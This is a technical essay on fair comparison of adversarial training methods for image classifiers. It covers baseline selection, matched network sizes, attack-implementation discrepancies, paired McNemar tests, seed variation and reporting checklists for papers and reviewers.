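Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation. This conclusion depends heavily on which version of PGD-AT is the baseline. Of the 19 other methods in the full CIFAR-10 table, 15 beat plain PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but none beats PGD-AT with weight averaging. None beats the weight-averaged version on CIFAR-100 either, and on Tiny-ImageNet only LIET does, by 0.11 points.

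The averaged row is almost certainly the right baseline. The recipe is described as applying weight averaging and label smoothing (softening the training labels) to every method, so the plain PGD-AT row looks like the exception. The plain row is also 4.18 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got for PGD-AT on ResNet-18 with the same weight decay and no averaging. The learning-rate schedule is the most likely reason, given what Rice and colleagues found about smooth schedules, but the label smoothing also differs. Averaging adds 6.16 points here, compared with 1.41 in the recipe experiments of Gowal and colleagues, so it may mostly be making up for problems caused by the rest of the recipe.

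The efficiency claim still holds against the stronger baseline. NuAT comes within 0.39 points of averaged PGD-AT in 42% of the training time, and LIET comes within 0.50 points in 37%. However, LIET is from Pan and Yao's group, and people usually know best how to get good results from their own method.

### Does a shared recipe favour some methods?

One objection to this design is that a shared training recipe can still help one method more than another. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method gets them, but that doesn't follow. In experiments by Pang and colleagues on WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.47 points for PGD-AT, 2.89 for TRADES, 1.42 for the "Free" method and 1.07 for a single-step method. A benchmark that used 0.0002 would have made PGD-AT look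 worse relative to the other three.

Some components work poorly under the wrong training recipe. For several activation functions, Pang and colleagues had to cut the weight decay to a tenth of its usual value, because the usual value gave much worse networks. NuAT may be a similar case. It ranks second on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it scores 14.41% under AutoAttack, about half the score of the leaders. The method may fail on harder data, or it may need a different penalty weight there, but the benchmark results don't show which.

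One reply is that a method that needs retuning for every dataset has a real defect. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) make this argument for fast adversarial training in *SORA*. Several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and the tuning runs use up the time the methods were supposed to save. They therefore use one set of hyperparameters for their own method throughout and run each competitor at the single best configuration from earlier work.

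I find this convincing for claims about cheap training and less so for claims about robustness.

 A group with plenty of compute will tune whatever it uses, so for robustness the fair comparison is between tuned methods.

Equal tuning means the same number of trial runs for each method, and the count should include runs made while developing the new method. Extra trials raise the best score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose they make none, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best of ten runs then averages 0.35 points above the mean, and the best of two averages 0.13 above it. A group that compares its best of ten runs with a baseline's best of two therefore starts with a lead of about 0.2 points.

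Tuning should cover the same range of shared settings, such as weight decay and learning rate, for both methods. Each method also needs some of its trials for its own settings, such as the TRADES weight, whose best value depends on width. If the budget allows, the paper should also report results with both methods trained under one shared recipe. If the new method wins both with tuning and under the shared recipe, objections to how the methods were tuned matter much less.

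### The same attack code

Two implementations of the same attack can give different results, as Rice and colleagues noticed with PGD. Under the attack from the TRADES paper, the TRADES network had 56.6% robust accuracy and Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD-AT network had 57.7%. Under their own version of PGD, the figures fell to 55.0% and 56.8%, so PGD-AT's lead grew from 1.1 points to 1.8. Testing each network with a different implementation could have given a lead of either 0.2 or 2.7 points, depending on which implementation was used for which network.

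Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored an attack by the smallest perturbations it could find. Plot a network's accuracy against the perturbation limit, and a better attack gives a curve that falls faster. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the curve for the best perturbation that any attack found for each image, the score is

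$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit at which the combined attacks defeat every image. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the attack always found the smallest known perturbation.

Under the usual threat model, APGD, the PGD variant inside AutoAttack, scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and 77.5% with the version in ART, a popular software library. Under a threat model that limits the sum of all changes, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the second pair of scores without naming the threat model, so readers could easily assume the usual one.

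The cause was ART's default of starting the attack from five random points, where the original code starts from one. ART's version therefore used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for another library, AdvLib, because the original code used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used the loss that doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

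These scores average over all perturbation sizes, so a drop of 20 points in the score doesn't mean an error of 20 points in robust accuracy at 8/255. With a larger budget of passes, the extra restarts might even help. The results still justify Cinà and colleagues' advice to audit the attack code before trusting it. A quick audit is to run the attack on a released network and compare the result with the network's AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench. Checking which perturbation the code returns is also useful, because many programs return the last one they tried, even if an earlier one already fooled the network.

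A weak attack can make the comparison unfair even when both methods use identical code. In the FastAT table, LIET beats averaged PGD-AT by 1.64 points under PGD-10 but loses to it by 0.50 under AutoAttack. SSAT scores 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different accuracy. For a network with robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

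$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0050,$$

or 0.5 percentage points at 57%. If two networks had each faced their own 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.7 points, and a lead would have to reach 1.4 points to stand out from chance.

But both networks face the same images. Some images are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which network is better. Only the images on which exactly one network is right matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the new method's network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the baseline's does. Score each image $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ accordingly. The average score is the difference in robust accuracy, $(b-c)/n$, and the usual formula for the standard error of an average gives

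$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If neither network were better, each of the $b+c$ images would be like a coin toss, and the lead $b-c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. So the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This is McNemar's test.

Suppose the new method's network has 57.6% robust accuracy and the baseline's has 57.0%. Both are right on 5,230 images and wrong on 3,770. Only the new network is right on 530, and only the baseline is right on 470. The lead is 60 images, which gives $z = 60/\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.9$. A lead this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so it is at best weak evidence that the new method is better.

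The same lead of 60 images can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the networks disagree:

| Only new network right | Only baseline right | Standard error, points | $z$ | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 270 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1% |
| 530 | 470 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 1,030 | 970 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 18% |
| 2,477 | 2,417 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 39% |

Two unrelated networks would produce the last row, which gives the same standard error as testing on separate sets of images. Two published accuracies are not enough to calculate $b$ and $c$, so step 6 saves the outcome for each image. The paired test can't be run against a baseline copied from an earlier paper unless the network or its per-image results were released.

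### Variation between seeds

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, not the methods that produced them, because retraining either one with a different random seed would give a different network. With enough test images, even two networks from the same method would differ significantly.

Only repeated training can measure this variation. In the FastAT results on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over three seeds under AutoAttack was between 0.08 and 0.41 points for 15 of the 21 rows. It was larger for the rest, reaching 25.27 points for ELLE. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give about that deviation, and a single run would then have shown only one of those two results.

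The test statistic for two methods with $k$ runs each is the difference between their averages divided by $\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/k}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations over seeds. For averaged PGD-AT and NuAT, that is $0.39/0.135 \approx 2.9$. With only three runs each, the threshold is about 2.8 instead of 2, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The statistic just exceeds this threshold, but a table of 21 rows allows many comparisons, and a few of them will pass by luck.

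If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.23 points across runs, two runs of each can detect a difference of about 1.0 point, three runs can detect about 0.5, and five can detect about 0.3. Many claimed gains are between half a point and one point, so three runs of each method is a reasonable minimum.

The seed test treats the 10,000 images as fixed. That is fine for a claim about the CIFAR-10 benchmark itself. For a claim about new images of the same kind, both sources of error count, and a rough total is

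$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{images}}^2 + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{k}}.$$

This slightly overstates the error, because both terms include some of the variation between seeds. In the invented example, the error from the images is 0.32 points. With one run of each method and a standard deviation of 0.23, the total error is 0.45, so a 0.6-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors. Three runs each would reduce the total to 0.37. More seeds would help less and less, because the test set stays the same size.

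### When only one size is affordable

WRN-34-10 needs about twelve times the operations of ResNet-18, so one run of each method on WRN-34-10 takes as much compute as about 24 runs on ResNet-18. That is enough to reproduce the baseline twice, try six settings for each method and train five final networks for each. The two WRN-34-10 runs would leave no compute for tuning or a second seed, and a difference of less than about 0.7 points between them would be very weak evidence that either method is better.

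For most groups the smaller network is the better choice, as long as they limit their claims to networks of that size. Results on ResNet-18 don't always carry over to larger networks. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus, a smooth activation function, raised PGD-10 accuracy by 0.72 points on ResNet-18 but lowered it by 0.16 points on WRN-34-10. They suspect that smoothness helps mainly when a network is too small for adversarial training. Another method that compensates for low capacity could likewise improve results on ResNet-18 but not on a larger network.

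A claim about large networks has to be tested on a large network. The best size is then one at which a strong baseline already has public code and a released network. The released network can be used to check the attack, and a single retraining run covers steps 2 and 3 because it both reproduces the published figure and supplies the matched baseline. The compute saved is best used for a second and third seed.

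## Report the comparison so that others can check it

A matched comparison convinces readers only if the paper shows what the researchers held equal and where each number came from. Existing standards cover part of this, but none requires researchers to report a baseline on the new method's network, or to say whether they retrained the baseline or copied its number.

### What existing standards require

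Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to "clearly identify the most successful ideas in training robust models". To make the attacks reliable, they accept only networks that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and classify without running an optimization loop. They also run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures.

The rules don't limit network size, and an entry records little about it. Each entry is a short file that gives the architecture's name, the perturbation limit, whether training used extra data, the accuracy claimed in the paper and the accuracy under AutoAttack. For the WRN-34-20 of Rice and colleagues, these accuracies are 58% and 53.42%. Croce and colleagues' example file has no field for parameters, FLOPs, training compute or seeds. Its closest field to a measure of compute is the number of forward passes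 per prediction, which would be 1 for both ResNet-18 and WRN-70-16.

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks of all sizes together. Pan and Yao object that readers can't tell whether a gain comes from "a better training algorithm or simply from a more expressive model", and they make the same complaint about training settings and synthetic data. The ninth-place entry shows the problem with data. It is a WRN-28-10, ranked two places above a WRN-70-16. The extra-data column lists the larger network as using extra data and the smaller one as using none. But the smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic images, which are mentioned only in a note under the paper's title. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images, and the column also lists it as using no extra data.

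A single leaderboard ranking is the right way to show which network is most robust. Croce and colleagues also suggest searching the leaderboard by architecture to compare methods on the same network. In the April 2026 copy, searching for WideResNet-34-10 leaves 22 of the 99 rows. Of those, 20 are for networks trained without extra images, real or synthetic, though their training recipes still differ.

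*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences. Under its checklist, authors should state a precise threat model, design attacks against their own defence, report the attack settings and clean accuracy, and release code and trained networks. They should also compare their results with earlier work and explain important differences. A difference in network size could count as important, but the checklist is mainly meant to catch weak attacks and has no separate item for network size.

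NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, covers the experiments themselves better. Authors answer a list of questions with yes, no or not applicable. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) include a recent version in *USAD*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples. Its guidelines ask authors for:

- "scripts to reproduce all experimental results for the new proposed method and baselines", and a list of any experiments the scripts leave out;
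- the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them;
- error bars, with an explanation of what varied between runs;
- the compute for each run and in total.

The first item nearly requires authors to label copied baselines. No script can reproduce a result copied from another paper, so read strictly, the item would make authors list it as an exception. But they could also read the item as covering only the experiments they ran. The wording goes back to at least NeurIPS (2022), which told authors that the main results "include your new method and baselines".

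Authors can answer "yes" on this checklist without giving much information. For example, Zhou and colleagues answer yes to the question about compute, but in their justification they list processors, memory and disk space and no running times. NeurIPS (2026) doesn't give reviewers much more help, since its general criteria cover whether the evidence supports the claims but don't mention baselines or network size.

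Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, rates nine sources on adversarial robustness as partly, mostly or fully reproducible. The top rating means the code, data and configurations are all public. A paper could receive this rating even if all its baseline results were copied from networks of a different size.

*AUTO-ART* also contains a good example of why the source of a figure matters. It lists ten models from RobustBench, and three of them have the robust accuracy of a different network:

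| Network in the list | Robust accuracy there | On RobustBench | Network the figure belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.58% | 60.73% | WRN-106-16, same paper |
| ResNest-152, *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* | 60.27% | 62.79% | WRN-34-10, same paper |
| WRN-70-16, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable* | 71.07% | 63.35% | a modified WRN-70-16, different paper |

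Anyone who copied the first row as a WRN-28-10 baseline would set the target 3.85 points too high. Giving the model's RobustBench identifier would make this mistake much easier to spot. For example, `Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_extra` specifies the paper, network, augmentation and data.

### A minimum report

The list below is enough for a reader to check a comparison between networks. In the last column, "new" marks items that none of these standards requires.

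| What to report | Why readers need it | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Network name, blocks per stage, width factor, parameter count | The same name can refer to different networks | Name: RobustBench; the rest: new |
| FLOPs per image and the counting rule | Networks with equal parameters can differ twofold in computation | New |
| Training cost of each row, with the hardware | Longer training or a second network may explain a gain | NeurIPS |
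| Number and source of extra images, including synthetic ones | Extra data can outweigh network size | RobustBench, in part |
| Training recipe, checkpoint rule and number of tuning runs, for both methods | Weight decay alone can change robust accuracy by five points | Recipe: NeurIPS; tuning runs: new |
| Attack, version, settings and number of test images | Robust accuracy depends on all four | Carlini and colleagues, in part |
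| Number of training seeds and the spread | A small lead may be due to chance | NeurIPS |
| Origin of each baseline: copied, attacked again or retrained, with the exact source | A copied figure includes another group's recipe and attack | New |
| At least one baseline on the new method's network | It measures the method effect directly | New |
| Code, checkpoints and the outcome for each test image | Others can repeat the attack and run a paired test | Code and checkpoints: Carlini and colleagues; outcomes: new |

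It is easy to get a parameter count slightly wrong by including unused layers, such as the extra stage in the FAT code. RobustBench's code may create the same stage, because it builds the WRN-34-10 from *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* with the `sub_block1` option on.

The name "AutoAttack" doesn't specify which attacks were run or on how many images, so it doesn't identify a test either. The RobustBench instructions include a quick demonstration on the WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues that uses 50 test images and only two of the four attacks. It gives 52% robust accuracy, while the full test gives 59.53%. Running fewer attacks should give higher robust accuracy, so the lower figure must come from the choice of images. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

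The spread needs a label as well. Croce and colleagues report how much AutoAttack's result varies with the attack's random seed, which is a different quantity from the variation between training runs. NeurIPS also asks authors to say whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error, so an unlabeled "±0.2" could mean a standard deviation of either 0.2 or 0.35 between runs.

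If a paper has room for only two additions, the best choices are the origin of each baseline and the matched row. Readers can often recover a parameter count from public code, but they can't tell from a table whether somebody retrained the baseline or what the matched result would have been.

### One results table, before and after

All methods and accuracy figures in this example are invented. A paper reports these results and claims that its method improves robust accuracy by 2.2 points over the best baseline.

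| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline A | 49.0% |
| Baseline B | 53.4% |
| New method | **55.6%** |

The corrected table adds one experiment, Baseline B on the new method's network. The parameter and operation counts are from the real networks, but the training times are invented.

| Method | Network | Parameters | Operations per image | GPU hours per run | Origin of the row | Clean | AutoAttack |
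|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.56 billion | not published | copied from paper A, one run | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| Baseline B | WRN-34-10 | 46.2 million | 6.7 billion | not published | copied from paper B, one run | 84.9% | 53.4% |
| Baseline B | WRN-34-20 | 184.5 million | 26.6 billion | 90 | retrained, three runs | 85.8 ± 0.2% | 54.6 ± 0.2% |
| New method | WRN-34-20 | 184.5 million | 26.6 billion | 108 | three runs | 85.5 ± 0.3% | 55.6 ± 0.2% |

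A note under the table can hold whatever the rows have in common:

> We trained all networks on CIFAR-10 without extra data and tested them with standard AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. WRN-34 networks have five blocks per stage. We count a multiplication and its addition as one operation. The retrained baseline and the new method use the same training recipe (in the appendix) and had six tuning runs each. For both, we used the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. The ± values are standard deviations over three training seeds.

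On equal networks, the new method leads by 1.0 point, well beyond what chance would explain for three runs each with a spread of 0.2. The other 1.2 points of the original claim are the difference between the two rows for Baseline B, which combines the effects of the larger network and the new recipe. Separating these effects would require rerunning Baseline B on WRN-34-10.

The 6.6-point lead over Baseline A is little evidence of a better method, because published gains suggest that moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-20 adds between four and nine points by itself.

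The abstract can now claim a 1.0-point gain over Baseline B on WRN-34-20, with 20% more training time. This gain is less than half the one first claimed, but readers can check it.

### What a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer who finds two network sizes in a results table can take easier steps before asking for new experiments. The steps below start with the easiest.

1. **Ask what the networks are and where the baseline came from.** The authors should be able to give the blocks per stage, the parameter counts and the source of each copied figure within a day. Some mismatches disappear at this point, as when WRN-32-10 and WRN-34-10 both have five blocks per stage.

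2. **Look for the missing row.** Somebody may have trained the baseline at the right size already. Suppose a submission compares its WRN-34-20 with the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, which RobustBench lists as a WRN-34-10 with 44.04% robust accuracy. The same leaderboard has a WRN-34-20 that Rice and colleagues trained using PGD-AT with early stopping, at 53.42%. Using that row instead removes 9.4 points from the submission's lead without any new training.

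3. **Compare the gap with the likely size effect.** If the new method wins by four points on a WRN-34-20 against a WRN-34-10, size probably explains less than half of the lead. If it wins by one point, size could explain all of it.

4. **Ask for one cheap run if the answer would change the decision.** The table below gives the main options.

5. **Ask for wording that fits the evidence.** This costs nothing, and it's the only remedy left if the authors can't run anything more.

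| Extra run | Approximate cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a released baseline network of the right size | under two hours | Whether the lead survives on equal networks under the same attack |
| Train the new method on the baseline's network | one training run | Whether it beats the published baseline at that size |
| Train both methods on ResNet-18 | four hours, if both take as long as PGD-AT | Whether the method has a clear effect on a small network |

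Talluri reports that the full AutoAttack test takes 18 minutes for ResNet-18 and 90 minutes for a 70-layer wide network on one A100 GPU, but elsewhere in the same preprint gives about six minutes per model. The longer timings are safer for planning, and even by those the attack takes much less time than training.

The first two runs keep the baseline's old recipe, and the third provides little evidence about larger networks. But if the new method leads by two points on ResNet-18, the reviewer can accept that it has an effect there, even with one run per method.

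The existing evidence often supports a useful claim that is narrower than the one in the abstract:

| Evidence | Wording it allows |
|---|---|
| Baseline copied from a smaller network, with a lead no larger than the size effect | "Our WRN-34-20 is more robust than the published WRN-34-10" |
| Baseline copied from the same network | "More robust than the published network, with a different training recipe" |
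| Baseline copied from a larger network, with the new method clearly ahead | "More robust than a published network with four times the parameters" |
| Both methods retrained, but only on ResNet-18 | "Improves on the baseline on ResNet-18" |
| Both methods retrained on the network of the main result | "Improves on the baseline by 1.0 point on WRN-34-20 under the same recipe" |

The conference rules support such a request. NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* (2026) says that claims should reflect "how much the results can be expected to generalize". The rules also protect authors who comply. The guidelines in *USAD* say that reviewers will be instructed not to penalize honesty about limitations, and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines count improved efficiency as a contribution. Authors who match a baseline's robustness with a smaller network therefore don't need to claim a better training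 method as well.

### The objection that matched runs cost too much

Small groups could fairly object that only large laboratories have the resources to retrain baselines. The PGD-AT run on ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark took just under two hours. The times below for larger networks are estimates that assume training time grows in proportion to operations per image.

| Network | One run | Two methods, three seeds each |
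|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.9 hours | 12 hours |
| WRN-34-10 | about 23 hours | about 6 days |
| WRN-70-16 | about 5.6 days | about 34 days |

These times are for a single GPU, without tuning or extra data. A matched comparison on ResNet-18 can run overnight, while one on WRN-70-16 would take a month. So the objection matters for large networks but hardly at all for small ones.

It also applies to only part of the minimum report. Blocks per stage, parameter counts, FLOPs and the origin of each baseline take an afternoon to write down, and the authors already have the training settings and times. Only the matched row needs another long run, and one such row meets the minimum without retraining every baseline.

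If a group trained its new method on WRN-70-16, adding one baseline run of the same size roughly doubles the compute for final training, assuming the methods need similar time. If that is too much, the group can train both methods on a smaller network, since a WRN-70-16 run takes almost six times as much compute as a WRN-34-10 run.

This doesn't help a group whose method is only supposed to work on very large networks. A single matched run at full size may be the most that reviewers can reasonably expect from them, and the group should state that they have no estimate of the variation between seeds. If they can't do even one matched run, they can still publish the result as a record or as a trained network, without claiming that the method caused the improvement.

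When a group releases the checkpoint of a network that took a lot of compute to train, others can use it as a baseline and attack it in an hour or two instead of training it again. RobustBench distributes many of the networks on its leaderboard, but it also accepts entries with private weights, for which others can only copy the reported figure.

Mixed tables can also disadvantage small groups. A good method tested on ResNet-18 will usually rank below a mediocre one on WRN-70-16. A matched row is the easiest way for a group with one GPU to show that its method is better.
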